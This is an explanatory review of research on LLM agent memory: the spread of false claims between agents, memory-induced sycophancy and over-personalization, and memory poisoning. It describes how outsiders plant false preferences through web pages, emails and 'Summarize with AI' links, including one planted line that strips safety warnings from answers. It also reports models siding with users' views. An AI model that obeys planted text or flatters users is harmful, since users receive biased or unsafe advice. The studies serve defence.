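In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) put one agent with instructions to promote a false claim among five without such instructions. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private summaries and searched a simulated web. Agents that accepted the claim published articles supporting it, which the others could then find. The study used 540 claims, all about invented things.

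When asked directly, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims. After ten rounds, the share of ordinary agents that accepted a claim averaged 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Some of this acceptance is reasonable, since an agent that reads several articles about a new product has no obvious reason to doubt that the product exists. But the four Qwen models also accepted an average of 82% of the claims the researchers had classed as impossible.

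In tests with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues removed the dishonest agent after the fifth round. Five rounds later, acceptance of its claim had changed by less than one percentage point. By then the claim was in the other agents' summaries and articles. An agent that checked its sources would have found several that seemed independent but had all taken the story from the same place.

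Both experiments began with agents told to mislead, and neither involved claims about people. They show how a group passes on a falsehood, which could just as well start as an honest misunderstanding.

Gossip between agents can also be useful, because it lets an agent avoid a cheat without first being exploited by it. In RepuNet, a system for groups of language-model agents, each agent keeps a reputation for itself and for the others. It revises these after dealing with another agent or hearing about one from a third, then decides whom to keep dealing with. RepuNet's developers report that this kept cooperation from collapsing in the three scenarios they tried. Cooperative agents formed clusters, and agents that exploited others lost their connections.

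When agents rely on gossip, a false bad reputation can outlast a false good one, especially if the agents that believe it pass it on. An agent that hears an unreliable partner is trustworthy will discover the mistake the first time they deal with each other, but an agent that hears a reliable partner cheats will avoid that partner and never get the experience that would correct the mistake. Recording who witnessed the original incident with each warning would let an agent see that five warnings all came from the same quarrel.

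### Whether naming the source is enough

Labels do little to help a model decide how far to believe a record. Kwon tried labeling records as unverified. In the access test, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong grants from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. The label also made some models doubt accurate records, and Claude Haiku 4.5 escalated 74% of requests that it should have decided itself. A stronger instruction not to trust the record made every model escalate every request, whether the record was right or wrong.

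Changing the sentence itself worked better. Kwon told the model that writes the memories to keep any doubt, attribution or sense of time the speaker expressed. Wrong grants based on hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and firm statements stayed firm, so the agent could still act on them. Part of the reduction came from the agent escalating more often (70%, up from 35%), which is the right response to a rumour. In So and colleagues' test, putting the owner's name in the sentence also worked better than a tag. Both findings suggest that models give more weight to what a sentence claims than to a comment attached to it, although neither study explains why.

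Yu and colleagues report that labelling trustworthy web pages as official reduced acceptance of false claims only from 84.4% to 83.4%. This is weaker evidence against labels than it looks, because the official pages never mentioned the invented things in the claims. A correction sent to every agent after the claim had spread reduced acceptance to 27.8%.

Suppose Maya asks the household assistant whether they can afford a bigger flat next year. A record that says "Maya says Tom is leaving his job" names its source, but most of the models in Kwon's test would probably still plan without Tom's salary. "Maya suspects that Tom may leave his job" gives the assistant a reason to work out the budget both with and without his salary. Including Maya's name matters most if she later says she was mistaken, because the assistant then has to find every record that relies on what she said.

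A label is more useful when ordinary software enforces it, because a language model may ignore it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which any of three measures stopped a shared store from returning another user's entries. The measures were separate stores for each user, a filter on the recorded owner, and an ownership check before the text reached the model. In So and colleagues' test, a similar filter reduced password misuse from 35 of 60 tasks to none, but it left the agent with no usable memories in at least 44 of the 60. The filter had to rely on a language model to guess the owners, and that model identified 69% of them from ordinary usernames and none from phone numbers.

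Software can avoid guessing the owner by recording who it is when it saves the memory, since it usually knows who is logged in. If it infers the owner from the conversation instead, the label may be wrong. When So and colleagues began the line by naming the user as the owner of someone else's password, DeepSeek's model and Claude Sonnet 5 used the password in 32 and 30 of 35 tasks, about as often as when the record named no owner.

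## How an accurate memory can mislead the agent

A record can be accurate, up to date and attributed to the right person, and still make an answer worse. One way this happens is over-personalization, in which the assistant uses a remembered fact that is irrelevant to the question. For example, it might fill an explanation of mortgages with tides and anchors because it knows the user loves sailing. Another is memory-induced sycophancy, in which the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's remembered views, even when the question expresses no opinion. If a user once called renting a waste of money and now asks whether renting or buying is cheaper in Leeds, the assistant may favour buying because it remembers that the user does.

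Researchers classify sycophancy in different ways. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one form of over-personalization, alongside irrelevance and repetition. Distinguishing irrelevance from sycophancy is useful because some remedies reduce irrelevance but have little effect on sycophancy.

Whether a remembered fact is relevant depends on the request as well as the fact. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a liking for Sichuan food, which is irrelevant to a question about the weather but may matter to a food order. Being vegetarian always matters to a food order. An agent therefore has to judge a memory's relevance for each request, rather than only once when it writes the record.

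### How often true facts get in the way

To test for irrelevance, Hu and colleagues used language models to write questions that call for no personal details. In one, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. "Baiting" questions touch on a user's interests without being about the user. Another model scored each answer for avoiding needless personal references, where 100 is best. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

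| Memory | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 |

An agent with no memory of the user can hardly fail this test, so the first row doesn't show that agents should go without memory. The other rows show how often memory affects answers when it shouldn't. The memory systems returned entries even for unrelated questions, when they should have returned nothing. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. Attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, is only a rough guide to what caused an answer. The memories retrieved for baiting questions closely resembled those questions, so a stricter search wouldn't reliably exclude them.

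About half of the benchmark tests repetition, by measuring how similar a model's answers are to a set of different questions about one interest:

score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers

GPT-4o-mini scored 71.9 without memory and between 54.0 and 63.3 with it. The drop is weaker evidence of harm, since a user may want answers that have a common theme.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models. Each prompt contained 4 to 16 short memories about an invented user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the model fails if they distort its answer. Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage. In another 200, the question calls for a neutral answer, but the memories record the user's beliefs or identity, and the model fails if it sides with the user. Another 100 cases test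 whether the model uses memories it needs. The table shows failure rates for seven of the models and the median for all 18.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Needed memories missed or partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.0% | 96.0% | 59.0% |
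| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Median of 18 models | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o leaked little but failed to use half of the memories it needed. Gemini 3 Pro used nearly all of the memories it needed but sided with the user in every sycophancy case. Across the 18 models, scores for using memories were only weakly related to scores for ignoring them, so the two skills seem largely separate.

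These rates don't describe ordinary conversation. A search program generated many pairs of memories and questions and favoured the ones that made models fail. Each model also answered every leakage and sycophancy case three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the case. If q is the chance that a single answer fails, and all cases are equally hard, then

failure rate = 1 − (1 − q)³

A failure rate of 53% then corresponds to q ≈ 0.22. If instead some cases always fail and the rest never do, q is 0.53. So a model with the median rate leaked in 22% to 53% of its answers to these hard cases, and sided with the user in 72% to 98%. The memories themselves caused most of the leakage. When Pulipaka and colleagues swapped memories at random between cases, the leakage rate fell to between a twelfth and a half of its former level.

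### Advice after two weeks of real conversation

Invented users may not resemble real ones. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversation from 38 students at US colleges. The students took their everyday questions to a study chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation with it and sent an average of 90 queries.

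The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, such as whether the user was wrong not to show more enthusiasm. They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as "agreement sycophancy" if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

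| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 30% to about 75%. The profile was much shorter than the conversations it was drawn from, yet it had a far larger effect than they did in three of the five models. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest the instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student.

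Some of the increase had nothing to do with knowing the person, since synthetic chats with no personal details also raised the rate, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The models also didn't agree more with the students whose personalities they had described more accurately. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time, so small differences in the table may not mean much. GPT 5.1's results stayed steady, so extra context doesn't make every model more agreeable.

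### Better understanding, closer mirroring

Jain and colleagues also measured "perspective sycophancy", in which a model adopts a user's viewpoint, even if it doesn't praise or agree with them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student compared an explanation written with their conversations in the prompt to one written without them, and rated how closely each reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. The students also rated how accurately the model had guessed their political views, from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if it had made no guess.

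The effect of the conversations on the rating has two parts:

change in rating = b₁ + b₂ × accuracy of the guess

The first part, the effect of having any conversation in the prompt, wasn't statistically significant in either model. The second part was, with b₂ at 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A model with a very accurate picture of the student's politics therefore wrote explanations that scored closer to the student's views than those of a model that had made no guess, by 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

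A model can flatter a stranger, but it must know something about a person's opinions to echo them. The longer histories and better inference of mental states that make an agent more helpful can also increase this mirroring, because they give it a more accurate picture of the user's views. The agent may therefore be least likely to offer another viewpoint to the people it understands best.

The effect is modest, and the study can't show that understanding caused it, because the researchers didn't control how much each student revealed. The ratings also can't distinguish a model that ignores a student's politics from one that guesses them wrongly and mirrors that guess, because in both cases the student sees little of their own view in the answer. Models that understand users poorly may therefore tailor their answers just as much, but to the wrong views.

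Suppose the household assistant has correctly recorded that Maya suspects Tom may leave his job. Maya asks, "Do people usually update their CVs just before they resign?" The record is evidence of what Maya thinks, not of how employees behave. If it sways the assistant towards yes, Maya may mistake an answer influenced by her own suspicion for independent support. Without the record, the assistant would probably have added that people also update their CVs after a course or before a promotion.

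### A lost correction and a misleading label

An assistant can correct a user's mistake and later remember only the mistake. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences with a test called MIST. In short simulated conversations, a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. A model then answers a multiple-choice question on the subject, with either the whole conversation or a memory system's notes on it in the prompt. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with no context but answers in line with the misconception when given the conversation or notes.

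On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep's notes, 34.3% with MemOS's and 41.2% with Mem0's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Each moral question has only two options, and the correct one is whichever most people would endorse, so a model may have treated the user's moral view as a legitimate preference.

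Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the extraction step, which keeps snippets of what the user said and drops the assistant's reply. In one comparison, the simulated assistant either supported the user's misconception or challenged it. Challenging it lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Mem0 had apparently stored the user's belief accurately but not the assistant's objection.

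The way the software presents the text matters about as much. The researchers varied the content and the presentation separately, with these sycophancy rates on moral questions:

| Presentation in the prompt | Extracted notes | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|
| As stored memories | 31.2% | 21.4% |
| With minimal framing | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| As earlier turns of the chat | 20.0% | about 6% |

Replacing the conversation with notes added 10 to 15 points, and so did presenting the same text as stored memories instead of earlier chat. Even a conversation that included the assistant's correction was more than three times as harmful when presented as memory instead of earlier chat. This may be because a list of memories reads like a list of things the answer should take into account.

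A model can also go wrong after retrieving everything it needs. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses five tasks to distinguish how a memory should affect an answer. Three test whether the agent misuses a preference. It shouldn't, for example, treat a user's fondness for a city as evidence that the city is a capital, leave required content out of a team report because the user likes concise writing, or rank the user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. The other two tasks require the agent to use memory, either to follow a user's latest preference instead of an earlier one or to make a suitable recommendation.

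With three of the memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. On questions where evidence conflicted with preference, A-Mem gave the small model Qwen3-8B both pieces of information every time, but the model answered only 26% correctly.

### Where the tests agree

The studies put memories in front of the models in different ways and compare the results with different baselines.

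| Study | Source of the memories | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Memory software, run on long conversations | The same model without memory |
| Jain and colleagues | Real conversations, and profiles made from them | The same model without context |
| Bensal and colleagues | Memory software, run on short simulated conversations | The full conversation |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Ready-made lists in the prompt | Different models on the same cases |
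| Xiang and colleagues | Memory software, run on simulated conversations | No memory, or the full conversation |

All five papers find that information about the user can make answers less relevant or more agreeable in most of the models tested. This happens with and without memory software, so extraction can't be the only cause. In PersistBench, models had high failure rates when given ready-made lists of information about the user, which no software had extracted or retrieved.

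MIST and MemSyco-Bench differ on whether a full conversation is safer than notes. In MIST, it usually was. In MemSyco-Bench, the full dialogue lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions from 74.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy with the memory systems was between 56.3% and 63.4%, so most of the drop also occurred with the full dialogue alone. The two studies used different models and conversations, and an assistant's correction can protect a model only if the conversation contains one.

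The choice of test also changes which models look safe. GPT-5.2 had the lowest leakage and sycophancy rates in PersistBench, but in MIST it gave way on two in five moral questions when Mem0 supplied the memories. All five studies predate the GPT-6 models, and none measures how often these failures occur in everyday use.

### What people gain from being remembered

Memory often helps an agent do what users want. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that remembered style preferences from an earlier session made fewer mistakes such as writing too much or using the wrong language than an agent without memory. It also scored higher on satisfaction, though the score came from a set of rules, not user ratings. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) reports that memories with useful background made answers more complete. Agents that lacked the memory a question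 depended on were more likely to hedge or decline to answer. Memories that looked relevant but were wrong for the question lowered accuracy.

Remembered information can also correct a model's mistakes. Bensal and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the user had been right. On questions the model had first got wrong, correct information from the conversation or the notes led it to the right answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The moral results come from only about ten questions, because the model rarely got moral questions wrong unaided. Still, the results suggest that models follow what they remember about a user whether the user is right or wrong, so how much this helps depends on how often the user is right.

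When people compare answers directly, memory has no clear advantage. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the answer written with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without it in 41.9%, and judged the rest about equal. They more often preferred the version with memory from GPT and Claude, and the version without it from Gemini. When the instructions pushed for more personalization, the preference for answers without memory rose to 49.3%. People can like sycophantic answers, so their preferences are an imperfect guide, but these results count against the idea that more personalization always pleases them.

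### One fact, two requests

In an invented example, Omar's assistant has correctly recorded that he hates owing money. He has £12,000 in savings earning 4% a year and wants a £12,000 car. He can pay cash or take an interest-free loan and repay it in 36 equal monthly instalments.

First he asks, "Which one leaves me with more money?" The loan does, because if he pays the instalments out of his savings, he will still have about £800 in interest when the loan ends, before tax. His dislike of debt doesn't change this sum. An assistant that tailors its answer to his preference might say that cash is cheaper, or mention the £800 only after three sentences on the benefits of having no debt.

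Then he asks, "Which one should I choose?" The answer to this question may depend on the same record. The loan is worth about £22 a month to him, but he may gladly give that up to avoid three years of worry. An assistant that ignored his feelings and recommended the loan would make the mistake of considering only the money.

Both requests concern the same car, savings and debt, so a search by similarity would probably retrieve the record for both, and a filing system would put both under money. But the record is evidence about what Omar wants, so the assistant should use it when helping him choose between options, not when calculating what they cost. This rule still leaves room for judgment. After giving the £800 figure, the assistant could add that Omar has said he dislikes debt, which some people would find thoughtful and others presumptuous.

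### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to sort the memories before the model reads them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort memories under headings such as health, finance or family, and kept all the memories in the prompt. The best version let the model add its own headings. Another approach is to leave out memories that seem irrelevant, using either a similarity threshold or a second model to choose. The table shows average failure rates on PersistBench before and after each change. The first row comes from Hannoon and colleagues and the others from Pulipaka and colleagues, who used different models.

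| Remedy | Leakage | Sycophancy | Needed memories missed or partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings by subject | 56% → 47% | 97% → about 95% | 23% → 21% |
| Similarity threshold of 60% | 50% → 0% | 88% → 14% | 20% → 97% |
| Second model selects memories | 50% → 31% | almost unchanged | 19% → 27% |

Headings have little downside beyond the extra work of sorting, but most of the leakage remains. They work best when a memory clearly belongs to one part of life, and can fail when it belongs to several or the sorting model misfiles it. Hannoon and colleagues tested no more than 16 memories at a time, so headings might help more, or less, with the hundreds that a long-used assistant collects. The strict threshold scores very well on safety because it removes almost every memory, including those the user needed the assistant to keep.

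Neither headings nor a second model reduced sycophancy much, probably because the memory behind a sycophantic answer is often on topic. Omar's feelings about debt, for example, would pass any check that only tests whether a memory relates to money.

Instructions can specify what role a memory should play, but blunt ones have side effects. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full dialogue in the prompt, its accuracy rose by 31.6 points when a preference conflicted with evidence. On tasks that required personalization, its accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer made results worse by 10 to 28 points on average. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance from longer instructions, developed automatically from examples of failure, to sort memories by relevance and never treat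 a user's beliefs as fact.

Changing what the software stores may avoid some of this trade-off. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes with Mem0 and checked each on a separate test of recall.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
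| Summaries of the whole exchange instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two changes improved both scores, but neither is ready for use. The researchers labelled the assistant's replies as the user's words so that Mem0 would store them, and Mem0 then often merged the misconception and its correction into one confused opinion, recorded as the user's. The summaries had no way of reconciling new information with old, so contradictions would build up.

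The simplest remedy is to answer without memory. This prevents leakage completely, and for questions of fact it may often be the best choice. But the agent loses everything that depends on knowing the user, and sycophancy remains, since the models in the study by Jain and colleagues took the user's side in 30% to 73% of answers even with no context. Jain and colleagues suggest using the answer without memory as a check. An agent could write one answer with memory and one without, and look for differences that the question doesn't justify. This roughly doubles the computation for each reply, and the agent still has to judge the differences. Omar's two answers should agree about which option leaves him with more money, but they may reasonably differ about which one he should choose, because that can depend on what the agent remembers about him.

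## False memories planted by outsiders

A planted memory is a record that an outsider causes an agent to store in order to change the agent's later behaviour. The outsider puts text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document. The agent then writes the record itself, often as a fact about its user, so the outsider doesn't need access to the memory store. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

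Suppose Priya asks her assistant to summarise a music shop's guide to choosing a cello, and the assistant then saves the note "Priya prefers to buy from this shop." If she asked the assistant to remember that, the note is legitimate. If she only said the guide was good and the assistant read too much into it, the note is an honest error. If the shop put text in the guide to make assistants save that note, it is a planted memory. The wording is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show where the note came from.

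Planting a false memory often relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. An ordinary injection stops working when the session ends, because the context window is emptied. Dash, Ge and colleagues point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that the injected text has to be in the prompt every time it takes effect, while a planted memory has to be written successfully only once.

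An outsider can plant a false memory without giving the agent any instruction, because the agent may save a false statement that reads like useful background. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack that uses a true statement instead, so a reviewer looking for falsehoods would find none. A post correctly reports one person's preference, and an agent that reads the post stores the preference as its own user's.

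### Why the delay makes planting hard to notice

A planted memory may take effect weeks later, when the user has forgotten the page it came from, whereas an ordinary injection produces its strange answer in the same session. Security researchers at Microsoft give the invented example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog and later asks an assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends one company, and its answer doesn't mention the button. Users also expect an assistant with a memory to adapt to them, so they may mistake a biased recommendation for good personalization.

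The user may also never see the agent write to memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) notes that personal agents such as OpenClaw hide how they write to memory and process outside material in the background. If the agent showed each write as it happened, the user could step in.

### Real attempts, with unknown success

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were already trying to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of marketing, which it called "AI recommendation poisoning". Its researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found links that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Over 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, tried to make the assistant remember a company or website favourably, for example as a trusted source. (The body of the report gives 50 prompts and "more than a dozen" industries.) All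 the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance, and free software made such links easy to create.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft's researchers included only links they saw in email, so they would have missed many buttons on websites. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether a stored record changed anyone's advice. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier results. Its evidence that an assistant stored an instruction is a demonstration with an invented website. The Decoder's *Some summarize with AI buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshot, in which an assistant has saved the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Microsoft's accounts of a ruined business and an unsafe children's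 game are hypothetical.

Some independent evidence suggests that a stored preference can change what an assistant recommends. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of six models, reports that stored preferences for news outlets changed which outlets the models cited, while an irrelevant memory about houseplants made no detectable difference. The auditors supplied the memories themselves, so the audit doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

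### One user's records in another user's answer

In an early controlled experiment, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that one user of a shared agent could affect another just by sending the agent requests (*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*). The attack, called MINJA, worked because the agents kept records of past requests from all users and consulted similar ones when handling a new request. In one test, it led a hospital-records agent to look up the wrong patient.

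With agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on average 98.2% of attempts to insert a record succeeded, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests led to the wrong reasoning the attacker intended. More ordinary use sometimes weakened the attack. With one set of hospital data, its success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, but the rate stayed above 80% in two other settings.

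MINJA depended on a shared memory store. Giving each user a separate store prevents the attack, unless the attacker takes over somebody's account. Later attacks also work on private stores, because the planted text arrives in something the victim asks the agent to read. Researchers have since tested these later attacks on much newer models and followed planted records through many later sessions.

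### Preferences the user never had

A planted memory has to pass three stages before it has any effect:

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage for false memories about the user. They tested six models on 700 pairs, each containing a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how the assistant talked to the user, for example through a false belief or brand preference. In the other 200, it was meant to change how an agent carried out tasks. A program had refined the planted text by trial and error. The table shows how often models that managed their own memory stored the false record, and how often they later used it when it was in the prompt and the request was on a related topic.

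| Model | Conversation: stored | Conversation: used | Tasks: stored | Tasks: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Retrieval succeeded for 90% to 98% of related requests. For GPT-5.5 in conversation, multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50, so the false memory would affect about half of related requests. Pulipaka and colleagues' own combined rates for related requests ranged from 41% to 74% in conversation and from 3% to 66% in tasks, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, such as a question about tax when the false memory is about drinks, the rates were at most 1% in conversation and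 5% in tasks.

The high rates for the GPT models depended on the refined text. A cruder attack from earlier work planted conversational memories in at most 4.2% of cases with the GPT models and never with Claude, but in 62% to 79% with the other three models. The refined attack's rate also depended on the memory software, falling to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.6% for Claude when a separate program decided what to save.

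The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live websites. 24 worked on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. Because the researchers chose these from attacks that had already worked, the results show that attackers could plant false memories in real products, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

A planted preference can do harm even if it looks innocent. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five inexpensive models summarise a local news article and write their own notes about the user. One version of the article included an extra line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. The models later answered questions about 100 everyday decisions. The table shows how often they left out information the user needed.

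| Model | Saved a note about brevity or warnings | Key information missing, with the line | Key information missing, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 93% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 84% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | 34% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 3% | 4% |

The 65% for GLM overstates the effect of the planted line, because GLM also saved a note about brevity in 45% of runs without the line, when the user had asked for a two-line summary. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. Without the planted line, Gemini began by warning against running it in the garage because of carbon monoxide. With the line, it suggested only an eave or awning and left out the warning, though a fact-checker might find nothing false in that answer.

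Cahyono did not show that these omissions cause harm. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what the assistant had in memory. A capable model can supply the missing information from its own knowledge, but a person who has never used a generator may not be able to. Language models also wrote, checked and graded the questions, and no subject expert reviewed them.

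### Agents that save more and load it automatically

Dash and colleagues compared two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on their benchmark, MPBench, which has 3,240 attack cases. Both agents ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so the differences come from the software around the model. The last column in the table shows the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across all types.

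| Agent | Planted text stored | Stored record affected a later session | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| HERMES | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

HERMES's instructions lead it to save more, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives outside text more chances to get into a summary. The gap was widest for false statements that looked like ordinary background, of which HERMES stored 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%. HERMES also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, so a planted record is in the prompt without any search. Dash and colleagues say OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the agent searched for them. OpenClaw's current documentation describes some memory files that load automatically, so that explanation may not apply to every version or file.

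The two agents differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much each policy contributes. It also used only one model. In some cases, including email and web browsing, the researchers supplied the planted text with the request instead of having the agent fetch it. Still, the policies that seem to make HERMES vulnerable also help an agent with long tasks, so tightening them may make it less useful.

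*Hidden in Memory* reports much higher rates for tasks than Dash and colleagues' 17% for OpenClaw, even though its agents also ran in an environment built with OpenClaw. The results are compatible because Pulipaka and colleagues counted how often an agent used a false memory already in its prompt, while Dash and colleagues also included cases in which the agent never retrieved the false memory.

### The same attack on five memory systems

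*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that varies the memory software. It contains 155 long sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with each task in a separate session. The planted text appears once, in material the agent fetches, and the agent then continues its ordinary tasks.

The table shows results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The two middle columns cover storage and retrieval of plain planted text. The last three columns give the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

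| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Affected: plain text | Affected: refined text | Affected: after a long ordinary history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Four of the systems stored the planted text almost every time, but its later effects varied widely. Graphiti, which searches for links between people and things, often failed to retrieve the text. In one banking run, it stored the text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. In Letta, the plain text affected only 17% of runs but 15% of all later tasks, which suggests that when a planted memory affected a run, it affected most of the later tasks in that run.

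For the last column, the researchers first filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. Planted records then competed with more entries at retrieval, and in Letta they had no later effect. These runs also mixed different kinds of task, so the history doesn't account for the whole drop from the earlier columns. An assistant that knows little about its user may be easier to influence than one with years of notes, but Memora's 45% shows that a long history is not reliable protection.

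Planted records can also multiply, because an agent that follows one may save an account of what it did, which then supports the original. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted material included such a later copy, or 37% to 63% when the text was refined. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like established practice. Deleting the original record may leave the copies in place.

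Tests with three other models (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash) showed a similar pattern. A-Mem and Memora were consistently among the more exposed systems, and Graphiti was the least exposed. MemoryDojo does not test defences.

### False records of wishes, authority and character

The evidence is strongest for false memories of a user's preferences. Pulipaka et al. and Cahyono each planted preferences the user had never expressed and measured their effect on later answers.

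The evidence on planting false authority covers only parts of the process. In Kwon's access tests, agents mostly obeyed an unqualified record that somebody was an administrator, but the researcher had put that record in the prompt. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested stored roles, projects and backgrounds that made harmful requests look legitimate. Agents went along with 3.9% of those requests without memory and about 18% to 25% with it, but the person making the request had also planted the background. An outsider could probably give somebody false authority in the same way, but neither experiment tested the whole sequence.

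An agent's memory of a person's character may be harder to falsify than its other memories. Pulipaka and colleagues found that invented personal attributes were among the harder memories to plant, while commercial preferences were among the easiest. Claims that an outsider could make an agent distrust a particular person are mostly extrapolations from tests on products and tasks.

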